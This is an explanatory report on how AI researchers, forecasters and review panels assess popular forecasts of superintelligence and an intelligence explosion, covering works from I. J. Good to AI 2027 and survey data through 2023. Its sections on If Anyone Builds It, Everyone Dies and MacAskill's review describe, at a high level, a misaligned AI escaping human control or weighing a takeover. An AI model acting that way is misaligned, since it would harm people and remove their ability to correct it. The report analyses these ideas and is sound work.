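# How expert communities assess popular forecasts of superintelligence and an intelligence explosion

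## What do the popular forecasts claim, and which experts could judge them?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and technologists have predicted that people will build it, and that AI able to improve itself could reach that level very quickly. Books, essays and scenarios have since brought the prediction to a wide public. US Vice President JD Vance has read one of them, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Whether experts share the expectation depends on which experts and which part of the forecast, because the accounts make several predictions at once and the people who could judge them see different evidence.

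### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, though writers define the threshold differently. Kannegieter (2024), in a critique for the legal publication Lawfare, describes the AGI of one well-known essay as technology that automates complex knowledge work at or above the human level. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sets a higher threshold. According to a commentary on JD Supra, his AGI has to equal the most expert humans in all fields. Years could separate the two thresholds, so a date for AGI means little without a definition. Journalists sometimes also use "superintelligence" and "AGI" for the same thing, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* does.

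Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the work of building its successor, which then does that work better. It becomes an intelligence explosion if each round also comes faster than the last, so that capability rises very quickly. Recursive self-improvement doesn't guarantee an explosion, since each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and gave them an even stricter definition, in which the process at some point sustains itself without human intervention.

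Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Many people would now call a one-year takeoff fast, but it is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

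### Sixty years of forecasts

I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, made the classic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

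In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's forecast and made his own. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave this range because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point at which existing models of the world stop working. He thought it might come through AI, computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biological enhancement of the human brain.

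Kurzweil adopted the word "singularity" but changed its meaning. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he uses it for the moment when people merge with AI and multiply their own intelligence, which he places around 2045. He expects human-level AI by 2029, a date he first published decades ago. His main evidence is the falling price of computation. He calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing as in 2005.

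In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) dropped the term "singularity" because he considered it confused, and made the intelligence explosion a subject for academic philosophy. He did not predict a specific year. He reported surveys whose combined median estimate for human-level machine intelligence was 2040, but thought the respondents gave too little probability to later dates. He also thought it more likely than they did that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level machine intelligence.

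The forecasts of the 2020s are more specific. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, called it "strikingly plausible" that AI models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He extrapolated from trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, each growing roughly threefold a year. He then supposed that hundreds of millions of AGIs could automate AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into one year, and he forecast superintelligence by the end of the decade.

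*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar expectation as a dated story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, with superhuman AI arriving in 2027. The group published it in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played rehearsals of the events) and comments from more than 100 people. The story has two endings, one in which the race between developers continues and a more hopeful one in which it slows. Axios reported that members of the group have since proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, but that date is a policy recommendation, not a new forecast.

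In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people would lose control of a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods, and that it would kill everyone. Their prediction is about consequences, and its timing is loose ("years or decades", in the publisher's description) because they distinguish "easy calls" from "hard calls", as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains. They think the outcome of building superintelligence is easy to call but the path to it is hard, just as a person playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without knowing any of the moves in advance.

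Heads of AI companies have also named dates, and Gizmodo collected several from late 2024 and 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive before the end of Donald Trump's presidential term, which runs to January 2029. Elon Musk expected AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, and was "100%" sure that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030. These forecasts use four different thresholds, and only Musk gave a number for his confidence.

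### Four claims in one

Most of these accounts claim that AGI is possible and predict when it will arrive, how quickly superintelligence will follow, and how the result will affect people. Bostrom covered all four points in one cautious sentence, writing that human-level machine intelligence has a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, that it might perhaps lead fairly soon to superintelligence, and that the outcome could be anything from extremely good to human extinction. His article for a general audience that same year, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014), was much less cautious. It called human-level AI "very likely" if science and technology keep progressing, with superintelligence "shortly thereafter".

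A person can accept one of these claims and doubt the next. Bostrom expected human-level AI to arrive later than the surveyed experts did, but expected faster progress after it. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Soares all think superintelligence is possible and may be near, but Kurzweil looks forward to it, while Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop before building it. Good was at first even more hopeful, stating that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (*All quotes from Irving John Good*, organism.earth).

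So asking whether experts agree with *AI 2027* or with *Superintelligence* is not very informative. A researcher might be certain that AGI will come eventually, expect it in the 2040s, predict a takeoff lasting decades, and worry a great deal about the result. A newspaper could count that researcher as a supporter or as a sceptic. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a review of Bostrom's book, takes a better approach. The reviewer found that Bostrom often left his conclusions implicit, and so rebuilt the argument as separate premises to examine one at a time.

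### The people who could judge

Academic machine-learning researchers know the published methods and their failures in detail, and peer review trains them to look for weaknesses. However, they usually cannot see what companies have built but not released. That gap may be growing. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

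Staff of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, work with new systems months before outsiders do and can watch how far those systems help with research. But some of the interviewees told Field and colleagues that convinced believers tend to leave academia for these companies, and that companies which depend on investors have an incentive to exaggerate. Staff also can't learn from access to a model how the rest of the world will use it. One company researcher conceded that the labs have far less expertise in every field other than AI.

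Safety specialists study how advanced AI could cause harm or escape control. They have probably spent more time than any other group on takeoff and its consequences, which other researchers seldom have to consider in their daily work. But nobody can yet run an experiment on a superintelligence, so that part of their work relies heavily on arguments and analogies. The field also attracts people who already expect AGI soon. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, has recalled that in 2021 he discounted the short timelines he heard because he thought people in AI and AI safety were a biased sample.

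Superforecasters are people who have proven unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. They are practised at putting numbers on uncertain events, starting from how often similar things have happened, and revising their estimates in small steps. Many have no technical background in AI. Their records also come mostly from questions with clear answers within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting superintelligence.

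Once an AI capability exists, economists can say the most about how fast firms will adopt it, what will slow adoption, and how much growth will result. They have no special knowledge of what the next model will be able to do. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes economists along with computer scientists, industry professionals and superforecasters. One respondent, whom Gizmodo quotes without giving a profession, raised the sort of point an economist would make, that the economy may have thousands or even millions of bottlenecks that will become apparent only when everything around them speeds up.

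People who write popular forecasts are often experts themselves, by some reasonable definition. Lifland has done research on the robustness of AI systems and ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, worked at OpenAI. The remaining question is how typical they are of experts in general.

### How to read a forecast

A good timeline (a forecast of when a capability will arrive) spreads probability over many years. Phrases such as Aschenbrenner's "strikingly plausible" do not do this, and neither does the "serious chance" of far-smarter-than-human AI within a decade in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought. One reader may take "serious chance" to mean 10% and another 60%.

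When forecasters give numbers, they usually summarize the spread of possible dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the event has happened. The mode is the most likely year. The quartiles are the dates by which the chance reaches 25% and 75%, so half of the probability lies between them. In surveys, researchers often also use "median" for the middle answer among all the respondents.

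In AGI forecasts, the most likely year (the mode) tends to come before the median. AGI cannot arrive in the past, but it could take decades longer than anyone expects, so the distribution has a long tail of later dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the other 43% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2030, which is the median. This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year and still sees an 80% chance that AGI will arrive later. The combined survey estimates in Bostrom are skewed in the same way. They give a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, so the first two dates are 18 years apart and the last two are 35 years apart.

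*AI 2027* is the best-known case of confusion between a forecast's most likely year (the mode) and its median. When the authors began their first draft in January 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. By the time they published, it was still their most likely year, but their medians were later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from the authors' own organisation, the AI Futures Project, gives the April 2025 medians for AGI as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Lifland therefore helped to write a story set in 2027 while thinking it more likely than not that AGI would still be missing at the end of 2030. This was not dishonest, but the title made it easy to miss. In the post, the authors complain that The Washington Post compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's newer median of late 2030. His median had moved by about two and a half years.

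Conditional forecasts need separate care because they apply only if something else happens first. The surveys that Bostrom reported asked how long superintelligence would take, assuming that human-level machine intelligence existed. The combined answer was a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. To estimate when superintelligence will come, or whether it will, a reader has to multiply those figures by the chance of human-level AI arriving first. Someone who gives human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040, and gives superintelligence a 10% chance of following within two years whatever the date, sees a 5% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2040 and superintelligence follows within two years. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has its condition in the title, and a person could accept the whole argument while believing that nobody will build superintelligence this century.

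The same multiplication applies to a detailed scenario. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the authors had tried to pick the most likely course for the big questions, then had to fill in details they knew were each unlikely. They gave the specific goals the AIs adopt in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Even a chain of likely steps becomes improbable as it gets longer. Five independent steps at 60% each have about an 8% chance of all happening.

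## How have researchers received the best-known accounts?

Reviewers have mostly argued over individual claims in these works and have seldom accepted or rejected a whole work. Some of the fiercest exchanges were about dates, even where the author had put little weight on them.

### *Superintelligence* and the poll of 2016

Bostrom wrote about AI as a philosopher from outside the field. In February 2016 he spoke to an audience of mostly computer scientists at the annual conference of AAAI, a learned society for AI researchers. Vincent Conitzer, a professor at Duke University, saw nothing wrong with a "breath of fresh air". Many others thought the subject was too remote to worry about yet. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote on Twitter that AI researchers ran code while Bostrom ran arguments.

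The next month the society sent an anonymous survey, on Etzioni's behalf, to 193 of its Fellows, whom it elects for significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose "never".

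Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, as evidence that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat. He combined the last two groups, 92% of the respondents, and said they saw superintelligence as beyond the foreseeable horizon. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reprinted some of the Fellows' comments. One wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Another argued that programs could compete with humans on single-purpose problems, but that the world doesn't divide neatly into such problems.

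In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had asked only about a date and had inferred from the answers whether respondents saw a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reading counted him as unworried, although he is one of the best-known researchers in the field who worry about the risk. Dafoe and Russell also quoted Bostrom's statement that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They suggested another headline for the same data: 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

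They were right about the dates. The surveys in Bostrom's book had a combined median of 2040 for human-level machine intelligence, with superintelligence to follow, and 25 years from March 2016 is 2041. Someone who agreed entirely with those surveys could therefore have chosen "more than 25 years", the same answer as the Fellow who expected to wait centuries.

Their own evidence of concern came from Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. They reported that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the total combines a disappointing technology with an existential catastrophe. It shows that many leading researchers took bad outcomes seriously, but not how many feared extinction.

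The poll did find disagreement about whether superintelligence is possible, since a quarter of the Fellows said it would never come. Dafoe and Russell responded to this group by citing Lord Rutherford, who dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. One famous mistake by a sceptic is weak evidence of how often sceptics are wrong, and enthusiasts such as Good have also been wrong. None of the 80 Fellows expected superintelligence within the poll's shortest interval, which ended in March 2026 without one.

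Etzioni replied in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still thought his poll offered unique data, and did not answer the objection that he had never asked respondents about risk.

Some researchers had accepted the mechanism of an intelligence explosion. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, listed concerned researchers in his Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* to show that concern was not confined to outsiders. One was David McAllester, a machine-learning researcher and AAAI Fellow, who believed it inevitable that intelligent machines would be able to design and build smarter versions of themselves. Such a list shows that some serious researchers agree with Bostrom, but not what share of them do.

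The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, set out the sceptical case more fully in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). He argued that people who see a machine perform a task often wrongly credit it with the wider competence of a person who can do that task. He also warned against assuming that an exponential trend will continue. For example, the memory of a $400 iPod grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, then stopped growing at that rate because customers already had room for their music. Brooks also thought that superintelligence would not arrive suddenly in an otherwise unchanged world, since people would have adapted to many less capable machines by then.

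Brooks wrote his essay when a typical AI system did one thing, such as labelling photographs, and his point about competence fully applied to such systems. It applies less well to a model that writes software and proves theorems, although such a model can still fail at tasks that a person with the same skills would find easy. His warning about exponentials has held up better, because anyone who extends a trend still has to explain why it will continue.

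### *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's essay rests on trends of this kind, and its reviewers disagreed about how far he could extend them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a friend who had known Aschenbrenner when both worked on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote on his blog in June 2024 that the essay was one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read. He admired its clarity and concreteness, and thought it made a serious case that the world had not yet grasped what was coming. He was praising the quality of the argument, and gave no date or probability of his own.

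The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder was much less impressed. In a video that month, she accepted that AI would eventually outdo people but rejected Aschenbrenner's timeline because she thought he had badly underestimated two constraints, energy and data. Larger models need more electricity, and power stations and grids take years to build. Models also need new data, much of which would have to come from the physical world, perhaps through robots that someone would first have to build.

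Her objection is weaker against the software improvements that Aschenbrenner expected after the first AGI. A shortage of power stations would delay the first AGI, but he expected automated researchers to find better algorithms using computers that already existed, so the shortage would slow that work less. Whether algorithms can keep improving without much more computing power is a separate dispute.

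Other critics accepted that superintelligence was a real prospect but disputed what governments should do about it. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of AGI development in a national project, and thought that a lead of even months could be decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argued against a "Manhattan Project" for AI. They argued that a rival state would have a strong incentive to sabotage the project before it succeeded if it believed superintelligence would give the US permanent dominance. This objection grows stronger as governments take the prediction of a fast takeoff more seriously. They proposed instead a form of deterrence in which each power knows that others can disable a reckless attempt to build superintelligence.

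### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Several prominent people endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark called it "the most important book of the decade". Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Bruce Schneier, a computer-security specialist, also recommended it. These endorsements, written for the publisher to print, show that respected people found the danger credible, but not that they shared the near-certainty in the title.

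The philosopher William MacAskill called the book disappointing in a short review in September 2025 and objected to several steps in its argument. He is hard to dismiss as a sceptic about AI, since he co-wrote Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw an analogy with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to reproduce, but humans invented contraception, and they argue that an AI could likewise come out of training with goals its makers never intended. MacAskill replied that developers have far more control than evolution did, because they can choose the training data, test the result and try again. He also objected that an AI with somewhat wrong goals might prefer a safe bargain to a risky takeover. And he thought their book relied too heavily on a sudden jump from AI much like today's to AI that could overpower everyone, with little in between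 for people to learn from.

Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, made a similar complaint about the jump. In her view, Yudkowsky and Soares had years earlier based their case on expecting a very rapid intelligence explosion, and now kept the conclusion but hardly defended that premise.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that, however gradual the progress, there will be a first time that an AI is capable of overpowering humanity. All earlier tests will have been on AIs that weren't capable of this, and if people fail at that point, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. This is a good argument for caution, and it shows that the first real test matters enormously, but it doesn't show that people will fail it. The likelihood of failure depends on how much people can learn from weaker systems, and MacAskill disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about that.

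In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis's Higher Institute of Management rejected the whole argument of both *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement in the sixty years since I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion. He added that human researchers had conceived every major new AI design from 2023 to 2025, and that self-improvement experiments had produced modest gains for a cycle or two before levelling off. Following Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, he concluded that talk of extinction mainly distracts the public from existing harms, including surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

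El Louadi's demand for observations is reasonable, but his main evidence is too weak to support the conclusions he draws from it. One piece of it is a graph on which AI improves smoothly, with no sign of an explosion. He calculated the expected performance on the graph from the growth in computing power, using a known formula that assumes smooth improvement, rather than plotting measured performance. The graph therefore could not have shown a sudden acceleration from better algorithms, even if one had happened.

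He also compares spending with results. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink as models approach full marks, regardless of how their abilities are changing.

He also misdescribed both works, writing that they consider it almost certain that superintelligence will destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. *AI 2027* has a hopeful ending as well as a catastrophic one, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave the timing open. The line between "observable" and "speculative" risks is also less clean than he suggests, since his figure of more than 300 million jobs at risk, which he lists as observable, is itself a projection. His remaining point is that nobody had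 seen an AI sustain its own improvement by November 2025. This is weaker evidence than he thought, because if an explosion begins only once AI can do most research, there would be no sign of it before that point.

### The main rival account

Most of these critics tried to find faults in other people's forecasts, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered their own. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compared AI with electricity and the internet. They expected AI to transform society, as both of those technologies had, but called it "normal" because they thought people would remain in control and the transformation would take decades.

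Their argument depends on separating four stages that popular forecasts often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns a method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process of an economy reorganising around the technology. Each stage moves at its own speed, and a breakthrough in invention does little to speed up the later ones.

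Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite example is electricity. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came once they had put a motor at each machine and rearranged the factory to follow the flow of work, and once managers and workers had learned to run it. This took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to face similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used program for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in a study of its use in a hospital. Such failures give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

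Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. In their view, even an extremely capable AI gains power only when people connect it to money, machinery and authority, which people can withhold. They therefore expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people, particularly those working in teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Evidence can refute these predictions, whereas many sceptical essays make none that can be tested.

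An intelligence explosion is the hardest case for this account because it might not depend on diffusion. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its AIs to do AI research inside the company, so it does not have to wait for hospitals to change their procedures or factories their layouts. If a company could get from AGI to superintelligence that way, slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research has its own bottlenecks, and that the resulting system would still need access to the world before it could do much there. The main disagreement is therefore about how much an AI can accomplish before the rest of society adopts it.

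In November 2025, *Asterisk* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others from the AI Futures Project. The two sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, a standard well beyond the systems of the time, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developed and deployed in the near future. They expected AI to pass most existing benchmarks soon and to be at least as important as the internet. They also agreed that it might still fail regularly at mundane tasks, and that strong AGI might not arrive in the 2020s.

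Much of the rest concerned policy. Both sides thought that no one had solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. They did not want AI making important decisions or controlling critical systems. They supported transparency and outside audits of AI companies, and wanted governments to develop the expertise to follow what those companies do. Both thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one, although Narayanan and Kapoor consider it much less likely.

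If both sides expect AI to look normal until strong AGI arrives, slow adoption today supports neither of them. High benchmark scores don't do much to settle the dispute either, since both sides expected them. Better evidence would be whether AI can take over research inside the companies that build it, and how much that speeds up the research.

The AI Futures Project has since become more confident about its original date. In November 2026 it published a timelines update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites this update and a September 2026 working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and a Cambridge group on what would follow if automated AI research triggered an intelligence explosion. Policy institutes were by then planning for the possibility, though researchers had complained ten years earlier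 that Bostrom's subject was too remote.

### The AI100 panel of 2026

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts every five years to assess the state of the field. The panel that reported on 10 November 2026 had 12 members, including Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who chaired it, Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Because a standing committee of AI experts manages the study, the report comes closer than any single review to a considered view from established AI researchers.

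*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces in full the 12 takeaways with which the panel summarised its report, *AI Goes Mainstream*. None of them mentions AGI, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. They concern science, investment, cyberattacks, warfare, faked images and how little say the public has had in these matters. These subjects are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than to Bostrom's. According to Stanford's summary of a newspaper article about the report, the panel argues that the deployment of AI is a collective choice, not a technological inevitability, which is also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's views.

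But the panel did not dismiss the older worries. One takeaway is that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Another is that AI is already transforming mathematics and software development, which people had believed were beyond its reach. Wooldridge described "powerful general purpose AI tools" as an everyday reality, whereas a year earlier El Louadi had still called such models narrow.

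On the speed of progress, the panel found that scaling, the practice of building AI with ever more computing power and data, had driven the main advances since 2021 and was now running into shortages of both. Constantin's article was headlined that scaling "is running out of road", but the takeaway itself is milder. It also describes a shift towards reasoning and towards giving models more computing power while they work on a question, so developers may be changing their method without slowing down. Aschenbrenner extended two trends, growth in computing power and more efficient algorithms, and a shortage of computing power would weaken only the first.

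The panel also observed that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be in 2026. It wrote that if the pace continues, the next five years should be just as surprising. This statement is conditional and gives no date or probability, so readers can't derive a timeline from it. But it suggests that the members put limited trust in their profession's judgment about which developments are far away.

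The previous AI100 panel, in 2021, judged that machine-learning methods were "still far from producing fully general AI systems", though it saw important progress in that direction. According to the notice in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), Wooldridge would use his talk on the new report to revisit the 2021 predictions and the question of why the field's own insiders had underestimated how far they could get by scaling the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The 2021 panel underestimated progress even though it had the academic standing that critics found missing in Bostrom.

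## What do surveys of AI researchers find, and how far can they be trusted?

A review gives one person's opinion, and the AI100 panel had only 12 members. Since 2012, several groups have surveyed larger numbers of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the best-known survey, which drew 2,778 replies in October 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047. Only 29% of the respondents who judged the argument for an intelligence explosion thought it was likely to be correct. But two questions that seem to mean the same thing produced dates almost 70 years apart, and the researchers answered before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026.

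### The surveys and their dates

The survey figures in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came from questionnaires that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent out in 2012 and 2013 and described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Bostrom and Müller asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 (31%) replied, and 72 of those had attended conferences on AGI, which tend to attract people who already think AGI is achievable.

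Only 29 of the 100 most cited AI researchers replied. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2050, ten years later than the median for all 170 respondents. Dafoe and Russell drew their evidence of concern among leading researchers from the same 29 replies, so their "more than half" could be as few as 15 people.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed a clearer population, people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 it contacted authors from two of them, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 replied (21%). Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received 738 replies from about 4,271 authors contacted from the same two conferences (17%). In 2023 AI Impacts added three conferences and a journal, and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. It received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses (15%).

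The main question in these surveys has a much higher threshold than Müller and Bostrom's. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them, and assume that science would continue without major disruption. Other respondents answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

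| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The extra conferences do not explain the change, because the dates given by NeurIPS and ICML authors and by other respondents in 2023 differed by only about three months.

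The combined 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, so a researcher who agreed with it would have thought the date in *AI 2027* possible but unlikely. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the forecasts in *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* require only machines that can do AI research, not every task.

The individual answers behind the combined forecast also differ widely. Grace and colleagues warn that the margin of error around their 2023 curve is narrower than in 2022 only because more people replied, and that respondents were no closer to agreement.

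AAAI, the learned society whose Fellows Etzioni had polled, asked about methods instead of dates. Its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025) included a survey of 475 respondents. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that many researchers thought AI needed new ideas, but not that they thought AGI was far away, because a respondent could have expected those ideas to arrive within a few years. What counts as a "current approach" also changes over time. A respondent who meant only larger models trained on more text could be right even if AGI soon came from models that spend longer working on each question.

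AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote in the group's *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but the 2023 results still appear to be the latest the group has published.

### Do researchers expect an intelligence explosion?

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 879 respondents about an intelligence explosion. Each answered one of three versions of the questions. In one version, respondents read an argument that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI would "accelerate the pace of technological progress, including further progress in AI". According to the argument, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Respondents were then asked, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

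AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports the answers of the 299 people who received this version. AI Impacts used the same wording in 2016 and 2022.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
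| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |

In the 2023 column, 29% of respondents thought the intelligence explosion argument was "likely" or "quite likely" to be correct, 24% chose "about even chance", and 47% leaned against it. The first two groups make up the 53% who gave the argument more than a 40% chance of being correct. That figure is often misread as the share of AI researchers who expect an intelligence explosion, but it includes anyone who gave the argument a 45% chance, which means they thought it was more likely wrong than right.

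The published paper makes this mistake easier. One of its charts mislabels the percentages, putting "quite likely" beside 0–20%, and the caption groups the top three answers as a majority. With only 299 replies, the 53% has a margin of error of nearly six points in either direction, so it is uncertain whether even half of the researchers in the surveyed population would give the argument more than a 40% chance.

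The argument is also conditional. Respondents judged whether technological progress would become much faster once AI did nearly all research and development. They could agree fully with the argument while expecting AI to reach that point only in the 2060s. The faster progress might or might not include superintelligence.

Opinion on this question has barely changed. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its band, the average probability was about 44% in 2016, 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023. Over the same seven years, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved fourteen years earlier, so they came to expect very capable AI sooner without becoming more convinced that it would set off an explosion.

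Another 298 respondents had to assume that HLMI existed and estimate the chance that it would dramatically speed up global technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty years, the same as in 2016 and 2022.

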